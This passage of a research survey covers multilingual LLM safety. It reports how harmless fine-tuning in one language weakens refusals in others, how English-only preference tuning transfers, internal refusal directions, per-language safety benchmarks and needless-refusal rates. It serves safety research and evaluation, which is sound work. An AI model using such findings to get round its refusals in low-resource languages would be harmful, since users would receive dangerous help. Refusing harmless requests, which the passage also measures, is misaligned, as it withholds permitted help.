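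These results come from detectors trained in the language of the test. When Datta and colleagues trained the attention-based detector only on English and tested it on capitals, AUROC fell by 22% in German and 35% in Urdu. Urdu AUROC was about 52%, barely above chance. Training on all five languages raised it to about 67%, close to the 70% of a detector trained on Urdu alone. A team that tunes a small model in English and also trains its hallucination detector in English could therefore miss many errors in other languages.

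A detector's AUROC can be similar across languages even when its hallucination rates are not comparable. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks wrong answers above correct ones, while the hallucination rate depends on the threshold the researcher sets. The same threshold can flag too many correct answers in Bengali and too few wrong ones in German.

The labels also contain errors. Datta and colleagues counted a short answer as correct if it contained the exact text of the reference answer, so a correct place name in Bengali could count as a hallucination if its spelling differed from the reference. In their manual check, this rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% of the time in the other languages.

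### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with the same questions in every language, translated by people and drawn from several countries so that English does not always have the advantage. The reference for each answer should be in the answer's language and contain the same facts in every language.

Researchers need to check the detector in each language against answers written by the tested models and labelled by speakers of that language. They can then correct the hallucination rate for missed errors and false alarms.

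The report also needs to separate answer length, refusals and wrong-language output from the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 100 parallel questions in each of two languages:

| Result | English | Icelandic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in the right language | 95 | 60 |
| Answers in the wrong language | 0 | 25 |
| Refusals | 5 | 15 |
| Claims in right-language answers | 1,900 | 240 |
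| False claims in those answers | 190 | 60 |

The hallucination rate is 10% in English and 25% in Icelandic. An Icelandic user also gets only 1.8 correct claims in Icelandic per question, compared with 17.1 in English for an English user. The 25 Icelandic questions that the model answered in English need a separate accuracy check. If those answers are mostly correct, the developer should first teach the model to reply in Icelandic.

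## Refusals after harmless fine-tuning in one of nine languages

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests that the models could answer, such as requests for help with a crime. Later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when none of the new examples involves crime or safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat version of Llama 2 7B, which gave harmful answers more often after tuning on the Alpaca or Dolly dataset.

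Fine-tuning on very little harmless data can weaken refusals. In one setting in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model answered 83.0% of harmful test requests after full fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training reduced this to 54.2%, so the choice of examples matters, but ordinary fine-tuning caused much of the loss of refusals.

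Most of these experiments used only English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the harmless examples and found that the effects differed widely between models and languages.

### One thousand harmless examples

The researchers started with six chat models that already had dialogue and safety training: Gemma 3 at 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 at 0.6 and 4 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 English training examples modelled on Dolly, and the researchers read them to exclude anything related to safety. Gemini then translated the examples into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

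The team fine-tuned copies of each model on one language at a time, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. They trained three copies per language with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

The harmful requests come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with ten requests on each of 44 topics. The topics include terrorism and fraud but also medical and legal advice. Some developers are happy for a model to give legal advice, so a compliance rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the answers are dangerous.

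A reply counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with a warning. Every other reply counts as a refusal. Replies are classified by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on human verdicts, and its verdicts match human ones more than 80% of the time. The classification does not depend on whether the help is accurate, so a compliant reply may also be a hallucination.

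Hawkins and colleagues tested each copy in English and in its tuning language. They translated the requests with Google Translate, because chat models often refused to translate them, and native speakers checked all 440 translations in each language. They used NLLB to translate the models' answers into English for the judge.

### The three smallest models

The table gives compliance rates in percent before tuning, after a gentler version of the tuning, and after the main version.

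| Model | Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the tuning language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 / 44.1 / 65.5 | Same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 / 36.8 / 72.0 | 17.7 / 42.5 / 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 / 44.8 / 76.8 | 16.6 / 43.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 / 35.0 / 38.4 | Same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 / 42.1 / 49.5 | 13.2 / 25.9 / 25.8 |
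| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 / 43.0 / 50.5 | 23.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 / 66.8 / 69.8 | Same test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 / 68.6 / 72.5 | 65.7 / 47.9 / 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 / 46.0 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 12.6 / 4.8 |

In the main version, tuning Gemma on Portuguese raised its compliance from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese and from 30.2% to 72.0% in English. It complied with about 184 more of the 440 English requests, even though it wasn't tuned on English. Tuning on English also raised English compliance, to 65.5%, so Gemma would have lost most of its refusals whichever of these three languages the team had used.

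The tuning language mattered more for Llama. English tuning raised its English compliance by only 3.9 points, while Hindi tuning raised it by 16 points, from 34.5% to 50.5%. But Hindi tuning lowered compliance in Hindi from 23.0% to 13.7%, so a developer who tested the model only in Hindi would think it had become safer.

The two versions of the tuning differ in LoRA's scaling factor, α/r, which was 8 in the main version and 2 in the gentler one. Llama's English results keep the same order in both, with English tuning doing the least damage. Gemma's order changes, and with the gentler tuning, Portuguese did less damage to its English refusals than English did. Llama's drop in Hindi compliance disappears with the gentler tuning, which suggests that the stronger setting caused it.

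Differences of a few points mean little in any case, because the random seed alone can change the results by that much. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly five times, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, compliance on the same 440 English requests ranged from 73% to 82%. Averaging three seeds, as Hawkins and colleagues did, reduces this noise but does not remove it.

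These rates are also about twice the 38.4% that Hawkins and colleagues measured for Llama after English tuning. Fraser and colleagues used more than 14,000 examples with human-written replies, while Hawkins and colleagues used 1,000 with replies written by Gemini. The source of the replies may matter as well as the number of examples. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the replies with Llama's own, tuning did far less damage. They conclude that the main cause is unfamiliar content in the data rather than the mechanics of tuning.

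This might explain why Hindi examples disrupted Llama's behavior more than English ones did, if Gemini's Hindi replies were less similar than its English replies to what Llama would have written. Fine-tuning a model on its own Hindi replies would test the idea.

### When a broken model looks safe

Qwen3 0.6B became less compliant. Hindi tuning lowered its compliance rate from 83.2% to 36.5% in English and from 42.3% to 4.8% in Hindi. After tuning, the model also fulfilled fewer harmless English requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model, the smallest of the six, was breaking down. The benchmark counts a reply with no usable content as a refusal, so a model that can no longer write a proper answer scores well on safety.

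Results from longer training support this explanation. After five passes through the data, compliance often fell to zero across the models, which the team attributes to a collapse in ability.

Using a different judge could have led to the opposite conclusion about a broken model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions in English. Some of the tuned models answered harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these answers as unsafe. For the version that did best on the science questions, the measured share of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% before tuning to 48.7% after.

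The two kinds of judge can disagree about readable text too. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, its compliance rate was higher after the fifth pass through the data than after the first, but Llama Guard marked a smaller share of its answers as harmful. A model can respond to a harmful request with safe general information, which one judge may count as compliance and the other as harmless.

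Higher compliance does not always bring more toxic text. Fraser and colleagues used a Google tool to score the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. After tuning on Dolly, Mistral 7B's answers were more toxic on average, and the worst ones were more extreme. Llama 3.2 1B complied more often, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. In one case it technically fulfilled the request, but the text was essentially harmless.

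### Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters

The larger models generally changed less than the smaller ones in their families, and not always in the same direction. English tuning had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B's compliance in English, and tuning in other languages generally lowered it. But tuning in another language sharply raised compliance in that language, an increase that testing only in English would have missed. After Portuguese tuning, the model complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before.

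Hawkins and colleagues found that, in two-thirds of cases, the relative increase in compliance was larger in the tuning language than in English after English tuning. The models usually started with lower compliance outside English, so even a fourfold increase there can be a modest number of requests. Measuring the increase in percentage points can therefore reverse a comparison. Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Hindi rose 2.5-fold after Hindi tuning, compared with 2.2-fold in English after English tuning, but the Hindi increase was only 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in English.

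Llama 3.2 3B became more compliant in English after tuning in any of the nine languages. When the team tested it in the tuning language, compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. These are the only four of the nine that Meta officially supports for Llama 3.2, according to NVIDIA's *Model Information*. Hawkins and colleagues state that every model in the study supports all nine languages, which is inaccurate for Llama.

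The match could be a coincidence, but it has a plausible explanation. A model can't comply unless it can write a usable answer, and weak Greek or Tagalog may prevent this even after its refusals have weakened. Llama probably has some ability in these languages, since the fuller copy of Meta's description in Hugging Face's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct* mentions pretraining on more languages than the eight the model supports.

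Hawkins and colleagues ranked the languages by how much digital text and labelled data they have, then compared this ranking with the relative change in compliance in the tuning language. In the smallest Llama and Gemma models, compliance tended to rise more in languages with more data, with correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.70 for Gemma 3 1B. The other four models showed weaker correlations that could be due to chance, as did all six models when tested in English. The two clear results warrant some caution because they are two of twelve correlations, each based on only nine languages.

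Poor translation may contribute to this pattern. Native speakers checked a tenth of the tuning examples. They judged 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language, and only 59% of the Tagalog ones fully accurate. Irish was the only tuning language that did not greatly increase Gemma 3 1B's compliance, but this could be due to faulty examples rather than the language itself.

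Translating the answers was another source of error. In samples of 100 answers per language, NLLB preserved the meaning of 74% in Irish and Tagalog, compared with at least 91% in the other languages. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a judge can usually recognise compliance in an imperfect translation. That is reasonable for a long set of instructions, but less so for a short answer that depends on one or two words. NLLB also translated the untuned models' answers, so consistent translation errors would distort the change in compliance less than the compliance rates themselves.

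### Little connection with general ability

Overfitting could make a model both less likely to refuse and less capable. To check this, the team gave each model TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU knowledge test. The results follow no common pattern. In Gemma 3 1B, compliance and test scores rose together, and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same relationship more weakly. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while scores rose or stayed about the same.

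Gemma 3 1B complied with harmless requests about as often as before, so its higher compliance with harmful ones was not part of a general increase in helpfulness. Perplexity on English text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, fell slightly after one pass of tuning and showed no sign of damage.

A developer therefore cannot assume from a stable knowledge score that a model still refuses the requests it refused before. Ability may still matter, because TinyMMLU is an English multiple-choice test and does not measure how well a model writes Hindi. Qwen3 0.6B maintained its TinyMMLU score reasonably well while other signs pointed to collapse.

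### Measuring change inside the model

Hawkins and colleagues also looked for an internal change that would explain the different outcomes. They used 44 harmful requests, one per topic, and 44 harmless ones, all in English. For each request x, they recorded the vector h(x) that a given layer produces at the last token. They then averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

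v = mean of h(x) over harmful requests − mean of h(x) over harmless requests

The result is a direction that separates the two groups inside the model. The effect of tuning on it is

Δv = v after tuning − v before tuning

They measured this about 80% of the way through the layers, where tuned models consistently differed from the originals. They then reduced the results to the two dimensions with the most variation and calculated how far each tuned model had moved from its original.

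Compliance did not rise with the distance this direction moved, as it would if refusals depended simply on keeping the direction in place. In both Llama models, compliance increased most in copies where the direction had moved only a little, and stayed closer to the original rate where it had moved further. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, copies with small movements refused more often, while those with larger movements again stayed close to the original rate. The two smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, showed no consistent relationship between distance and compliance.

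Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that model families differ in whether they then tend to comply or refuse. The English-tuned copies may offer a simpler explanation. In five of the six models, these copies had moved furthest from the original, yet they often stayed closest to its compliance rate. These few distant points could produce much of the correlation on their own. The correlation would then run in opposite directions in Llama, where tuning in other languages raised English compliance, and Gemma 3 4B, where it generally lowered it. Repeating the analysis without the English-tuned copies would show how much of the correlation remains.

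Distance also leaves out the direction of movement. Suppose that v is (1, 0) before tuning. A change to (2, 0) means the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones more widely, while a change to (0, 0) means the average difference has vanished. Both changes have a distance of 1, but they would probably affect refusals very differently. The team also plotted the directions of movement and found that English-tuned models consistently stood apart, while Spanish and Portuguese often moved in similar ways.

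Another difficulty is that the measure compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent these two distinctions at different positions in the prompt, and that they are not always strongly correlated. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In that study, removing the standard tokens that follow a user's message lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the same requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

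The direction also comes from English requests alone, so it may reveal little about behaviour in Hindi or Irish. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested models on harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of model and language, the internal signal associated with refusal was less than 10% as strong as in English. The models represented literal and culturally adapted versions of a request in similar ways, so they seem to have encoded much of the meaning without connecting it to refusal.

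### English tuning tested in other languages

The main experiment did not test the most common situation, in which a developer tunes a model in English and people use it in other languages. Hawkins and colleagues tested the English-tuned copies only in English. They tested a Portuguese-tuned copy in Portuguese and English, but not in Hindi or Greek. The results show that harmless tuning in one language can change refusals in English, the language these models were trained on most, but not how much it harms refusals in a third language.

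In a smaller experiment, the team used the gentler setting to tune Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on English or Hindi, then tested each tuned model in both languages. The Qwen models generally became less compliant, by amounts that varied with the language. Llama 3.1 became more compliant in English, and English tuning increased its compliance more than Hindi tuning did. Llama 3.2 1B had shown the opposite order under the same setting, with 35.0% compliance after English tuning and 43.0% after Hindi tuning, so the more damaging language can differ even between models from closely related families.

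All the models in these experiments had also learned dialogue and refusals before the team began. The experiments therefore measure how easily a second round of tuning disturbs existing behaviour, not which refusals a base model would learn from its first conversations in one language. Tuning a model a second time is realistic, since many small teams start from a released chat model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a related finding by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who weakened the refusals of such models by tuning them on harmless data in new or artificial languages.

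Hawkins and colleagues have published their tuning data and the translated requests, so another team could test the English-tuned copies in the other eight languages without preparing new material. Adding factual questions in each language would show whether the copies that stop refusing also hallucinate more. Safety training in English would need a separate comparison, because its examples teach the model to refuse.

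## Training against harmful answers in English only

Developers train models to avoid harmful output, mostly using English data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. How well this training carries over to other languages depends on the behaviour, the model and the language.

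### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early and encouraging result in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models that newer ones have since overtaken, including the 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual model mGPT, on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

Training on pairs like these is called preference tuning. Li and colleagues used a common form of it, direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

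L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here y⁺ is the non-toxic continuation of prompt x and y⁻ is the toxic one. The model being trained assigns them probabilities p, a frozen copy of the original model assigns them p₀, and β is a fixed constant. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the non-toxic continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only on good replies, while DPO also makes a particular bad reply less likely.

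For the test, each model continued around 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored the toxicity of each 20-token continuation. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and the perplexity of the text under a separate language model (lower usually means more fluent).

| Model | Prompts with toxic text, before / after (%) | Perplexity, before / after |
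| --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 / 3.9 | 18.7 / 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 / 6.3 | 18.6 / 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 / 14.5 | 19.1 / 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 / 21.4 | 14.3 / 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 / 20.1 | 16.3 / 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 / 23.2 | 15.8 / 18.3 |

A prompt is counted if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so these figures are higher than the chance that a single reply is toxic. If every prompt were equally risky, mGPT's drop from 46.8% to 3.9% after training would mean that its share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.5% to about 0.16%.

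The larger models improved less, perhaps because of how they were trained rather than their size. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned the two smallest models but used a memory-saving form of LoRA for the others, which trained less than 2% of their parameters. They think this difference in method explains most of the gap.

Perplexity rose in all six models, so the cleaner text was probably somewhat less fluent. Li and colleagues also tested BLOOM 7.1B's knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, and its scores barely changed. But its MMLU scores were between 27% and 30% both before and after training, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they could hardly have fallen enough to show a loss of knowledge.

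### Neurons that several languages share

Li and colleagues then looked inside mGPT for the reason. Part of each layer works roughly like a large set of pattern detectors, or neurons. Neuron j's activation aⱼ is high when the input matches its pattern. The neuron adds aⱼvⱼ to the model's internal vector, where vⱼ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely to come next.

They trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction associated with toxicity, then picked the 100 neurons whose vectors were closest to that direction. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Several raised the probability of related words in more than one language, such as one that did so for words about propaganda and corruption in English, German and Russian.

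Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is causal evidence that the neurons contribute to toxic text in all these languages. DPO on English also lowered the neurons' activations in every language. This is a good explanation for the transfer, although DPO may also change other parts of the model.

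Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could predict much of this variation by checking, for each of 200 prompts in another language, whether the English sentence with the most similar internal vector was its translation. The share of correct matches correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity.

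A developer could run this check before any training, using only translated sentences. But the four languages that benefited least also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation may reflect the amount of pretraining text rather than alignment with English. The toxicity scorer also limited the test to languages with a fair amount of text, and Li and colleagues did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell.

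### Refusal training in twelve languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests rather than to avoid toxic text. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a dispreferred harmful answer. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language rather than translating them from one English set.

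The team started with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had deliberately altered to stop them refusing requests. It then trained them with DPO on different mixtures of languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer. The first number in each cell is for English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the second is for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

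| Training languages | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new training | 0 | 59.8 / 59.0 | 67.2 / 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 9.1 |
| First six languages | 17,334 | 2.6 / 3.9 | 0.6 / 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. Their 70B results support this, especially in Slovenian, where the English-trained model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests. At 8B, however, English-only training did better than the full mixture, with 2.5% harmful answers compared with 3.5%, averaged over all 12 languages, even though the paper describes the full mixture as best for both sizes.

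The full mixture also has 12 times as many examples as the English set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples. The 70B model may have needed both. A fairer test would spread 2,889 examples over the 12 languages.

After English-only training, the small model often replied in the wrong language, and the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. An English refusal of a Slovenian request counts as safe, so some of the small model's good result may come from switching to English, where it had just learned to refuse. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that forcing a small model to reply in the user's language can make it less safe.

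They then trained 11 more copies of the 8B model, each on one language other than English. English was still the best single training language overall. In seven of the other 11 languages, training in English left fewer harmful answers than training in the language itself. For example, 0.4% of Portuguese answers were harmful after English training, compared with 4.9% after Portuguese training. Training in Latvian transferred worst, leaving 35% of answers harmful in English and 33% in Polish.

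The model's proficiency in the training language seems to matter more than how closely that language is related to the test language. Krasnodębska and colleagues report better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, but their results support this only weakly. Spanish training worked well in Portuguese, but English training worked better. After Latvian training, 18.0% of answers in Lithuanian, a close relative, were still harmful, compared with 8.6% after Italian training.

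The original versions of these models refused most of the test requests in all 12 languages, before other developers removed that behavior. Training on English examples may have revived refusals the models had already learned in several languages, which is probably easier than teaching them to refuse for the first time.

### Why toxicity and refusal may transfer differently

To write less toxic text, a model mostly has to make certain words and ideas less likely, whatever the prompt. If languages share the neurons that represent those ideas, training in English can suppress them in every language. Refusing takes more steps, because the model has to understand a request in Slovenian, treat it as harmful, and then refuse instead of answering. Transfer can fail at any of these steps, even if the offensive words are already suppressed.

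RefusEU offers some support for this account. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran two toxicity tests on the same trained models, and harmful output fell from roughly 20% to below 5% in every training setup, with only minor differences between setups. On requests for harmful help, the same setups differed widely at 70 billion parameters. But the rate of harmful output was much lower to begin with on the toxicity tests, which left less room for differences to appear.

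The choice of languages could also explain part of the contrast. Li and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies in which refusals carried over poorly, but many of those studies covered low-resource languages that Li and colleagues did not test. Toxicity training might also fail in such languages, for example Hausa or Amharic.

### Harmful requests in four African languages

The weak refusal signal that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers found the direction between harmless and harmful requests as Hawkins and colleagues did, once in English (r) and once in the other language (s), then calculated

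retained signal = 100 × (r · s) / (r · r)

If r is (4, 0) and s is (1, 3), the retained signal is 25%. The model separates harmful from harmless requests in both languages, but mostly along a different direction in the second. A negative value means that harmful requests in the second language shift the activations the opposite way along r.

The only exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27% of the signal, compared with about −7% in Mistral and −1% in Qwen2.5. Native speakers who read the replies also found Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili. In one Swahili example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical sentences, so poor command of the language can't explain every failure.

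This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. A weak signal and a missing refusal could both result from poor comprehension, or from a tokeniser that breaks Amharic words into fragments. To test for a cause, one could add the English direction to the activations while a model processes a Hausa request and see whether it then refuses. Li and colleagues ran this kind of intervention for toxicity. The researchers also had no comparison language in which the models refuse reliably. If French retained only 15% of the English signal and the models still refused in French, the 10% in Hausa would be much weaker evidence.

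### Safety scores by language and category

An overall score can hide a failure confined to one topic in one language. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduces M-ALERT, a benchmark for finding such failures. It has about 15,000 prompts in 32 categories, with each prompt in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Friedrich and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge every reply. They call a model safe if at least 99% of its replies pass, unsafe between 90% and 99%, and highly unsafe below 90%. They tested about 40 models, and the table gives the percentage of safe replies for three small ones.

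| Model and category | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, all | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, tax crime | 100 | 98.8 | 93.0 | 67.7 | 97.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, propaganda | 55.1 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| Aya-23 8B, all | 68.8 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

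A model can be less safe in English than in another language. When asked for a fake news article about Donald Trump, Llama 3.1 wrote one in English but declined in German. Developers can use categories to apply local rules, for instance by leaving out the cannabis category where the drug is legal. Leaving out both the cannabis and propaganda categories raised overall scores by around 2 points.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how often a model behaved the same way on a prompt in all five languages. Llama 3 8B did so on 89.4% of prompts. Agreement would have been at least 95% if the model had failed on the same prompts in every language, and about 83% if it had never failed on the same prompt in more than one language. Its failures therefore overlap only partly, and a developer who fixes the ones found in English will miss many of the others.

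M-ALERT also gives some evidence on English-only tuning. Gemma 2's average across the five languages rose from 68.5% safe replies in the 2-billion-parameter base model to 98.7% in the English-tuned chat version. If all five languages had started at about the same level and only English had improved, the average could have reached only about 75%. English-only tuning can therefore make a very small model reply safely in these five well-resourced European languages. The result may not extend to languages with less text, and the score doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model refuses.

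### What translated prompts leave out

M-ALERT's prompts are translations, so the Italian prompts may refer to American politicians and drug slang. An Italian user could name a local extremist group or use a regional slur that no English safety dataset contains. A model that refuses the translated prompts may not recognise a harmful request that uses these local terms.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses templates to generate such prompts for 60 languages. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with a labelled gap, as in "Write a speech praising [extremist group]". It then translates the template and fills the gap with a general harmful term, a real local name, or something harmless, such as a village choir. The harmless version shows whether a model refuses because of the request itself or only its wording.

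The local versions were not generally harder to refuse. On one of the two test sets, five of the seven leading models compared gave fewer harmful answers to the local versions than to the translated ones. But the local versions exposed different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues changed only the name in each request, fewer than half of the requests that drew a harmful answer in either version did so in both. Of those that drew one in only one version, about 45% did so with the local name. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* likewise found no consistent effect of local wording on the internal signal.

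Neuwinger and colleagues then trained small chat models on data in 44 languages. They first fine-tuned the models on refusals and helpful answers, then used DPO on the models' own replies. The table gives results before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. The two safety columns are averages over languages other than English, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Needless refusals (%) | GSM8K (%) |
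| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 / 3.0 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 13.5 / 6.0 | 80.2 / 72.8 / 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |

Fine-tuning made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed much of that, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many as before. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. On OR-Bench, a separate English test, Llama's needless refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, so its good result in the table depends partly on test prompts that resemble the training data. The loss in mathematics is also large, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they mixed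 in caused it.

The gains extended to 16 languages that were not in the training data. In those languages, Llama's harmful answers to translated requests fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same as in the languages it had trained on. But Llama had trained on 44 languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues do not report a copy trained only on the English examples. RefusEU suggests that such a copy might do quite well in the better-resourced languages.

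Some languages also did worse than the averages suggest. In Hausa, one of the 16 new languages, Apertus 8B's rate of harmful answers fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. In Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps the original model wrote too little usable Amharic to give many harmful answers, and training improved its Amharic more than its refusals.
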